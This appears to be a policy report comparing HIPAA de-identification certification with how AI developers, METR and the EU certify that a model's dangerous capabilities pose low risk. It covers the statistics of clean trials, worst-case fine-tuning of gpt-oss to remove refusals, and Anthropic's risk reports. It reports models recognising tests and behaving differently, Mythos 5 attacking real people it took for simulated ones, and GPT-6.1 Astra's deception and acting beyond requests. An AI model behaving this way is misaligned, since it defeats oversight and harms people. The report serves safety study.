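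Developers seldom estimate the probability that a model will cause harm. Ziosi and colleagues report that they mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. For instance, OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. That rating does not account for how many novices want to create such a threat or how many people they might kill. An expert who certifies that a model is below the threshold therefore still has to show what its capabilities imply about the risk.

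The fourth step depends on elicitation. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training to make it answer and to make it better at biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. A tester who relied on the released version would have mistaken its refusals for a lack of knowledge.

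Testers can also underestimate a model that cooperates fully. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. An expert could check for this by training a model to hide an ability and asking the testers to recover it without telling them what it was. If they failed, their other negative results would deserve less trust. Stibbe and colleagues used a similar check on medical models, deliberately overtraining one to confirm that their test could detect memorization.

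### Worst-case fine-tuning

Britain's privacy regulator recommends a "motivated intruder" test for anonymized data. In this test, a reasonably competent person with no inside knowledge or specialist hacking skills tries to identify someone in the data, using sources such as the internet and public records. OpenAI ran a comparable test, but with a far more capable attacker, on the larger gpt-oss model before releasing it in August 2025.

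*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect data on harmful tasks and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The team played this role using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which trains a model by rewarding desired answers. After the team rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, the model refused almost none of them, despite the developer's safety training, and kept its general abilities.

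The team then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. It compared both with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold.

| Test | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point above o3 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Below human experts and o3 |
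| Four biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About the same as o3 on average |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Slightly better than before, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Five simulated computer networks | None broken into without hints |

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The study includes much of what a HIPAA expert would need: an assumed attacker, a budget, a threshold and a written analysis. However, Wallace and colleagues present the scores as one input to OpenAI's decision, not as a final judgment of risk.

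The team tried several other ways to improve gpt-oss's hacking scores, including training it on successful solutions from a stronger model and letting it choose the best of several possible actions at each step. No method added more than four percentage points. Because different methods reached about the same limit, that limit is more likely to reflect what the model can actually do.

An attacker could also keep trying. The team estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone searching public software for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed. Saying that the model usually fails is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that it cannot succeed, particularly if the attacker can tell which attempt worked.

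Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the model's maximum ability. Their training data were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and they did not try training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. An attacker with more money or patience might make the model more capable than they did.

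If OpenAI was wrong about o3, the comparison with it doesn't show that gpt-oss was safe enough, and the company was already treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Gpt-oss and o3 could also score the same and pose different risks, because OpenAI could restrict or withdraw o3, but nobody can withdraw gpt-oss.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that, on most biology tests, at least one of them already scored about as well. This comparison helps show what an attacker could do without gpt-oss. But if every developer compares its model only with the models already available, each release can add a little risk and still pass, and after ten releases the total increase could be large. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk.

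### What clean trials can prove

Developers that cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability may instead claim that its safeguards almost always stop people from using that ability. Testers can check this claim about how often the safeguards fail by making many attempts to get a dangerous answer and counting the successes.

Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of producing a dangerous answer, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another. The probability that n attempts in a row are clean is

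(1 − p)^n

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest p consistent with n clean trials at 95% confidence. For large n, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

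If the true failure rate were 1%, testers would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials. The 1% figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. But an expert with only this evidence could not rule out 10,000 dangerous answers in a million uses.

To show that the rate of dangerous answers is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials with no dangerous answers. If one trial produces a dangerous answer, they need about 4.7 million trials in total. At a rate of one in a million, there is a 63% chance of at least one dangerous answer in a million uses. An expert who wanted that chance to be no more than 5% would need about 58 million trials with no dangerous answers.

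Computers can run millions of short prompts, but a person or program also has to recognize the dangerous answers. If a grading program detects only 80% of them, the upper limit on their rate after 300 apparently clean trials rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Trials with people are far slower. Even 300 would be ambitious if each required a volunteer to attempt laboratory work for a week with the model's help.

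Engineers faced the same problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that could have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

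They found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly. If a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait would fall to 1.3 years. This may help with dangerous requests to an AI model, which are probably rare. If 1,000 people a year each made one serious attempt to get help with a weapon, three million trials without a success would put an upper limit on the expected number of successes of one in a thousand years. With 300 such trials, the limit would be ten a year.

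Fixing failures as testers find them does not overcome the limit. Butler and Finelli examined one program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed its bugs. They extrapolated the trend and estimated that programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion standard, and that finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. Every repair also produces a new version, so if a developer retrains a model after it gives a dangerous answer, the earlier clean trials were of a different model.

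Another possible shortcut is to combine safeguards, but this helps less if they tend to fail on the same requests. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one malicious request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If the two failed independently, one request in a million would get past both. But unusual wording that gets a dangerous answer from the model may also cause the filter to miss that answer. If the filter misses one in ten of the dangerous answers that actually reach it, the combined rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

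Butler and Finelli cite an experiment that ran a million inputs through 27 versions of a program, each written by a different person to the same specification. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers can measure how often two safeguards fail together only by testing them together, which again takes millions of trials.

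*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) similarly concluded that engineers can demonstrate higher reliability by combining tests with other evidence, such as a program's structure and the quality of the engineering, but still not enough for the most demanding uses. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508-7 later recognized how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability by statistical testing.

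### Forecasting rare failures

Jones and colleagues offer a partial answer to this problem. An ordinary test records only whether each answer was dangerous. Their method also estimates how likely each query is to produce a dangerous answer on any given attempt. A query that the model refuses every time in a short test may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing one.

Most of the danger comes from a few unusually effective queries. Jones and colleagues found that the success probabilities of these queries tend to increase in a regular way as testers consider larger sets. They fit a line to the ten highest values in a small test, after converting them to a logarithmic scale, and extend it to the number of queries expected in actual use. In this invented example, testers have measured the first two probabilities and forecast the others:

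| Size of the set | Chance that its most effective query succeeds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 queries | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 queries | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 queries | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The first two probabilities are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent shrank by a third when the set became ten times as large. The forecast assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase. A tester who recorded only successes and failures would almost certainly have seen 1,000 clean trials.

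Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how well the most effective of 90,000 would work, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all the set sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

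A certificate based on such a forecast would be more informative than one based on the 3/n limit, which requires only independent trials with the same probability of failure. But the forecast also requires the pattern among the most effective queries to continue beyond the tested range. Butler and Finelli warned that, for software, "extrapolation from feasible amounts of testing is dangerous", and the same caution applies here. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for sets up to about 1,000 times as large as their tests, but a popular model may receive a million times as many queries.

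They also assumed that real users would send the same mix of queries as the testers. They did not study attackers who learn from each refusal and change their approach, although those attackers matter most for a certificate about weapons. The method predicts dangerous answers, not completed attacks, so an expert would still have to estimate how often such an answer leads to harm.

### Where the comparison breaks down

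HIPAA experts can often use census figures to estimate how many people in a region share a patient's age and sex. Experts assessing AI misuse have no comparable register of people who want to make a weapon, so they cannot tell whether their test users resemble those people. El Emam's formula for patient data multiplies the chance of an attempt by the chance of success, so applying it to misuse would require an attempt rate that nobody has measured. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that expert opinion may have to fill such gaps, but note that its limits in this field are still largely unexplored.

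Because the population is unknown, testers cannot draw a random sample from it. The 300 trials behind a 1% limit may be variations on only ten ideas. If all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have only ten independent trials, and the limit rises to 26%.

Failures in use can also be correlated. Identifying one patient in a hospital file often does little to help identify the next, although the Netflix attack shows that one method can work on many people. With an AI model, one person can post a successful prompt online for thousands of others to copy, so the model might go months without a dangerous answer and then give 10,000 in a day.

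Low risk is harder to demonstrate through trials when the possible harm is severe. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of an epidemic that kills ten million people averages ten deaths a year, but society may find it much harder to accept than ten deaths every year. It may therefore insist on a lower limit for the probability of such an epidemic, which is harder to verify with a practical number of trials.

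A model can also become more capable after testing, even if its developer changes nothing, when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to better software. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin for such improvements and for the possibility that testers did not bring out the model's full ability. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often leave this margin out.

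Suppose the dangerous level on some test is 60% and a model scores 50%. An expert who only compares the two numbers would certify the model. But if users typically raised earlier models' scores by 15 points with better tools in the year after release, an expert who applied a margin of that size would refuse. Past gains may not predict future ones well, so the size of the margin is another judgment the expert should explain. For an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw after release, the expert should assume a stronger attacker and better tools than exist on the day of the test.

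### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a table of patient records under expert inspection, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

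A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. To look for a closer connection, Anthropic had an AI judge score evidence of what was happening inside the model. In 43% of its audit transcripts, the judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimated how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or whether the change was for better or worse.

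*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but changed who seemed to be asking. The models tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work at AI companies, but the differences were small on average.

Even experts with good access can disagree about what a test result means. AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5, but they disagreed over whether better training or awareness of the tests explained the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A certificate would be worth much more if the improvement came from better training.

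During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, without a valid basis, that its targets were simulated. They recommend counting harmful behavior as important evidence even when a model seems to think the situation is artificial. Good behavior under the same belief is weaker evidence, because the model might not repeat it in real use.

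Test awareness can invalidate the 3/n limit. Suppose a model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of 300 trials, and behaves differently whenever it does. Only the other 12 trials then resemble ordinary use. If all 12 are clean, the upper limit on the failure rate is 22% instead of 1%. This calculation is pessimistic, since a model may consider the possibility and still behave normally, but nobody currently knows the right correction.

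The problem is most serious for claims about how a model will behave. It affects claims about ability only if the model does worse than it could. Fine-tuning the model to succeed at the dangerous task should make such underperformance less likely, because the training rewards success whether or not the model identifies the task as a possible test. This is another reason to base a certificate on worst-case fine-tuning rather than on tests of the finished product alone.

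### Whether "generally accepted" methods exist

A HIPAA expert can find generally accepted methods in the federal statisticians' reports on disclosure control, but an expert on dangerous capabilities would have much less to rely on.

There is broad agreement that developers should test for dangerous capabilities. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU code of practice and guidance from the US standards agency NIST both rely on such evaluations. Some of the tools are also well established, including the binomial formula behind the 3/n limit. But there is no agreement on how to draw a conclusion about risk from the test results.

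Ziosi and colleagues list several questions on which the field lacks consensus:

- how to keep evaluations valid and reproducible as models improve
- how far test results predict effects in the real world
- how well safeguards work, given that few have a long record of use
- how much access outside evaluators need
- how to model rare risks with little historical data

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's score, and published reports often lack the detail another team would need to repeat the work. Developers also measure added risk against different baselines. One might compare its model with what people can do unaided, and another with a competitor's product, so two "small" increases in risk may not be comparable.

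Krywko likewise reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. HIPAA's single expert would rarely have all of that expertise. Certifying that a model poses little biological weapons risk would require at least a biologist who understands the steps in an attack and a machine learning specialist who can bring out the model's abilities.

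HIPAA's requirement for generally accepted methods therefore cannot yet apply to the claim that a model's dangerous capabilities pose little risk. A regulator could still require experts to use recognized statistics, publish their assumptions and explain every departure from common practice. Even consensus would not guarantee sound methods, since the Census Bureau followed accepted practice when it published the vulnerable 2010 tables.

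### Certifying narrower claims

An expert can avoid some of these problems by certifying a narrower claim. For example, other testers can check the claim that a model cannot break into any of five specified simulated networks without hints, even after fine-tuning, and one success would refute it. By contrast, a serious attack would not necessarily refute the claim that a model poses "little risk", just as one re-identified patient does not refute a HIPAA certificate.

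An expert can base such a claim on gpt-oss's failure to break into five networks because the networks were fairly easy. Wallace and colleagues designed four to be easy and the fifth to be of medium difficulty, and expected that a human professional could solve them all. A model that fails easy tasks will probably fail harder ones that need the same skills. The number of failures alone is very little statistical evidence. If the five networks were a random sample of similar ones, the model might still be able to break into up to 45% of them.

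This reasoning has limits, because AI models can be unexpectedly good at some hard tasks and bad at some easy ones. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss often failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or stopping too early. Better software around the model might correct those faults without adding to its knowledge of hacking. The expert should therefore report why the model failed as well as how often.

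A recent outside evaluation comes close to making this kind of claim. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could carry out AI research by itself. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate the work, but was uncertain. It gave the date of its observations, described its access to the model and referred readers to a later assessment based on more internal information. Unlike a certificate with a stated threshold, the evaluation did not put a number on "unlikely".

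A certificate of inability could state:

- the exact version of the model
- the task, and what counts as success
- the attacker's assumed skill, budget and tools
- the number of attempts and the method of grading them
- the reasons for thinking that an attacker would need to do this task
- the date or event that ends the certificate, such as the release of a much better tool

The claim that the task is necessary is the hardest part to defend, because an attacker might find a way around the task or combine the model with a human expert who can do it. A separate specialist in the relevant harm could sign that part, so that readers know whose judgment they are relying on. Readers might still think a certificate about one task means that the model is safe, much as customers misread a "HIPAA compliant" seal. The certificate should therefore name the important dangers it does not cover.

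Claims that a model can't do a dangerous task also tend to become outdated quickly, because each new generation of models can do more. Once a model can do the task, its developer has to rely on safeguards, and the expert again has to prove that failures are rare enough. Safeguards are weak protection for an open-weight model, because a capable attacker can remove them through fine-tuning.

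## Developers' risk reports and outside reviews of them

In a risk report, a developer argues that its models pose an acceptable level of risk. These reports are the closest thing AI has to an expert determination about a model's capabilities and behavior. Anthropic has published them since 2025, and METR, the research organization that assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, has reviewed several. Readers can therefore compare the developer's conclusion with an outsider's opinion of it, which they can seldom do under HIPAA because experts' analyses usually stay private.

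### Anthropic's ratings since 2025

Anthropic began with a pilot report, as practice for duties that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous models, might later impose. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own, against their developer's intentions, and contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

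In February 2026, a new version of the policy made the reports regular. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of an Anthropic system card, this version relies less on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall judgments of risk. A Risk Report covers all the company's models, while a system card describes one new model.

METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in all five of its published reviews, though not always with the reasoning. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the trial run, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the 2026 review, METR relied partly on the fact that people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. An expert who had to sign before release would not have had that evidence.

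| Anthropic's report | Risk | Anthropic's rating | METR's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed |
| Early 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| February 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or a weaker model | Very low | Agreed with the rating but not that the report supported it |
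| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low | Agreed, but questioned the method |
| August 2026 | Automated research | Low | Agreed, but thought a warning threshold might have been crossed |

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published between the February and August reports, rated the risk from misalignment as very low for Claude Mythos Preview, but higher than for earlier models. In November 2026, Anthropic rated it as low for Mythos 5.2.

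A risk rating can be right even if the argument for it is poor. In February, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed about the risk, but it had also seen non-public material, some of it from an earlier review. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It published an updated review to cover changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

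A HIPAA determination with the same weakness would be defective, even if its conclusion was right. Anthropic's rating did not depend on METR accepting its argument.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August runs to 186 pages and covers the company's models up to July 15. Its section on misalignment deals mainly with Mythos 5 and with "Model 2", which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes as an apparently more powerful model that the company does not plan to release. Anthropic divides its argument into eight claims, which are roughly as follows:

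1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about has a low expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment that nobody has found, and that is present in all situations, is very unlikely.
4. Undiscovered severe misalignment that appears only in some situations has a low expected harm.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is known or appears only in some situations.
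6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from undiscovered misalignment that is present in all situations.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could occur.
8. The risk from misalignment that someone deliberately built into a model is low.

The third claim rests on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behavior. Anthropic considers undiscovered misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" from each kind alone, and "very unlikely" from all four together.

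Combining evidence in this way is reasonable if the four kinds are largely independent. Suppose each finding is half as likely for a misaligned model as for a safe one. Four independent findings would then divide the odds of misalignment by 16. But if all four were reassuring only because the models had recognized tests and behaved well in them, together they might do little more than halve the odds. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

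The claims about safeguards rest on the company's internal measures. For example, Anthropic monitors records of how its staff use the models, runs models in isolated environments, reviews changes to its code and blocks some dangerous actions. It also included Claude's review of the assessment, which can hardly count as independent.

Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" mainly because of "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, according to its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise an estimate. Suppose an expert is sure that the risk is one in 1,000, then learns something that suggests a 10% chance that it is one in 50. The expert's overall estimate rises to 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029, nearly three times the original figure, although the expert still thinks one in 1,000 is probably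 right.

### What METR could see

METR reviewed two sections of the August report under very different conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

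A reviewer who sees only the report can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence Anthropic describes, but not whether the description is accurate. Similarly, a colleague who read a HIPAA expert's analysis without opening the patient file could find a mistake in the reasoning but not a miscounted group of records.

METR had much better access for the section on automated research, because Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July but considers it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. But the disagreement about the threshold could matter more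 in practice than the agreement about the risk, because the threshold gives no warning if the developer doesn't notice that its models have crossed it.

The models' abilities had also become harder to measure. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a cybersecurity writer, reports that the models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests. Such tests can no longer show that a model lacks an ability. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* adds that Model 2 scored well above Mythos 5 on a test of whether a model could substitute for the company's researchers.

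Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but readers who compare two reports then need to check whether "below the threshold" still means the same thing.

METR's better access did not give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the review, states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, and METR warns that much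 of it has several plausible interpretations.

METR's terms for reviewing companies are improving. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which the four participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, although METR cautions that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability". According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

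A review can only catch mistakes in what the reviewer examines. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic issued its February 2026 report during that period, apparently without knowing about the gap. It disclosed the gap in August and, according to ai.rud.is, revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

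None of the five reviews listed in METR's *Updates* covers the section on chemical and biological weapons. Reading the report would not have revealed the problem to METR anyway, because the Anthropic staff who wrote it did not know about it. Someone would have had to check that the filters were running. That is far easier than judging whether a model has hidden aims, but it requires access to the company's systems.

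### What "low" and "very low" mean

A rating in words is useful only if writers and readers understand the words the same way. In the 2025 report, Anthropic explained "very low but not negligible" by writing that its models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to later catastrophes. The explanation identifies the kind of event Anthropic had in mind, but "significant" is no more exact than "very low". METR expressed its agreement by calling the risk "low", and readers cannot tell whether it meant a higher probability than Anthropic did.

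Even Anthropic has mixed up the two ratings. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the alignment risk was "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body. Two months later, the company presented the move from "very low" to "low" as a real change in its assessment.

Research on verbal probabilities suggests that experts can disagree widely without realizing it. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Kent meant a probability of about 65%. He asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

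Organizations have since tried to standardize the meanings of probability terms, but their definitions differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for a probability of 0 to 10%, while the US intelligence agencies use it for 5 to 20%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) found that members of the public often interpreted the panel's terms differently from its scale, even when they could consult it. Their interpretations were closer to the scale when the sentences included the numbers as well as the words.

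The differences grow when an argument combines several such terms. Anthropic considers undiscovered misalignment in all situations "very unlikely", and its safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a resulting catastrophe. Suppose "somewhat likely" means 60%, and that such misalignment always leads to a catastrophe if the safeguards fail. The second assumption is too pessimistic, but it keeps the arithmetic simple:

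| Meaning of "very unlikely" | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 20% | 8% |

These figures are not Anthropic's. They show only that the same two phrases fit probabilities that differ by a factor of 200, including an 8% chance of catastrophe, which few people would call low.

A HIPAA expert can at least turn "very small" into a limit such as 0.09. Anthropic would have much less data to support a number, and a precise one could give false confidence. It could still publish a range, such as "between one in 10,000 and one in 100 over the next year". Reviewers could then disagree with the range, and readers would know which period the rating covered.

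### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer's internal judgment can also stop a release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without asking for further directions.

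OpenAI gave up a planned product because it decided that the model had failed the company's own standard. That is better evidence that a company takes its standard seriously than a series of reports in which every model passes. However, OpenAI both set the standard and applied it, and it confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it. If the company had quietly decided that the model narrowly passed, outsiders would have had little chance to object.

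A developer may withhold a model for reasons other than a failed safety test. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have kept Model 2 internal because it is specialized for internal work or too dangerous to release, or because releasing it would likely speed up competitors.

Withholding a model also removes less risk than withholding a patient file. A hospital that withholds a file avoids the risk that an outside recipient will identify someone. A developer that withholds a model can still use it to write code or run experiments, and some of the misalignment that worries Anthropic could do harm inside the company. A certificate required only before public release would therefore not cover the risk from internal use.

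### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has given more detail than most governments on how a developer should decide that a risk is acceptable. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which the EU's AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm.

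Under the Code, the developer sets its own criteria for accepting risk. It must define measurable risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, and may also refer to its tendencies or the likelihood of harm. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The developer then explains why staying within its limits keeps the risk acceptable, and adds a safety margin for weak tests, failing safeguards and later changes.

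A developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges each systemic risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise, it has to take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risk again. This rule is meant to produce decisions like OpenAI's on GPT-6.1 Astra. But two developers could set different tiers and reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models.

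The Code requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model in addition to the developer's own tests, with two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators for a given risk if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It may also proceed without them if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The developer does not need the evaluators' approval to release the model.

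Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta refused. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply whether or not a developer signs. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act has allowed the Commission to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. A signatory can use the Code to help show that it complies with the Act, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

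### AI Assurance Levels

METR had very different access for its two reviews of the August report, so readers should not give the reviews equal weight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences clear. A level describes how confident people can be in an audit's findings, not how safe the model is, so an audit at a high level could find that a model is dangerous.

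| Level | What auditors can do | Recommendation or status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Baseline for developers of frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company more broadly | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine a wider range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
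| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues, three of whom worked at METR, described AAL-1 in January 2026 as the peak of current practice. By that standard, METR's review of the misalignment section provided little assurance, because METR relied entirely on Anthropic's report. The access Anthropic granted in October seems closer to AAL-2. Even so, a team of six cannot check everything at a large company, and it may not notice if someone has deliberately left out evidence.

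Deep access also creates a security risk for the auditor. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had not reached sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some auditors see the most secret material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

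Assurance levels describe what the auditor knows, but readers of the published summary may know much less. An auditor could reach AAL-2 and publish a summary that omits all the decisive evidence. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators.

Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For instance, if a finding had assumed that bioweapon filters were working, it would have lapsed as soon as someone discovered that the filters were off. HIPAA has no such provision, although Quebec's reassessment rule comes close.

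### How the reports compare with HIPAA

| | HIPAA expert determination | Anthropic's risk reports | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A qualified expert | Anthropic, with comments from METR on some sections | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
| Stated threshold | "Very small", which the expert defines for the case | Ratings such as "low", and capability thresholds that Anthropic sets | Measurable tiers that the developer defines, with a safety margin |
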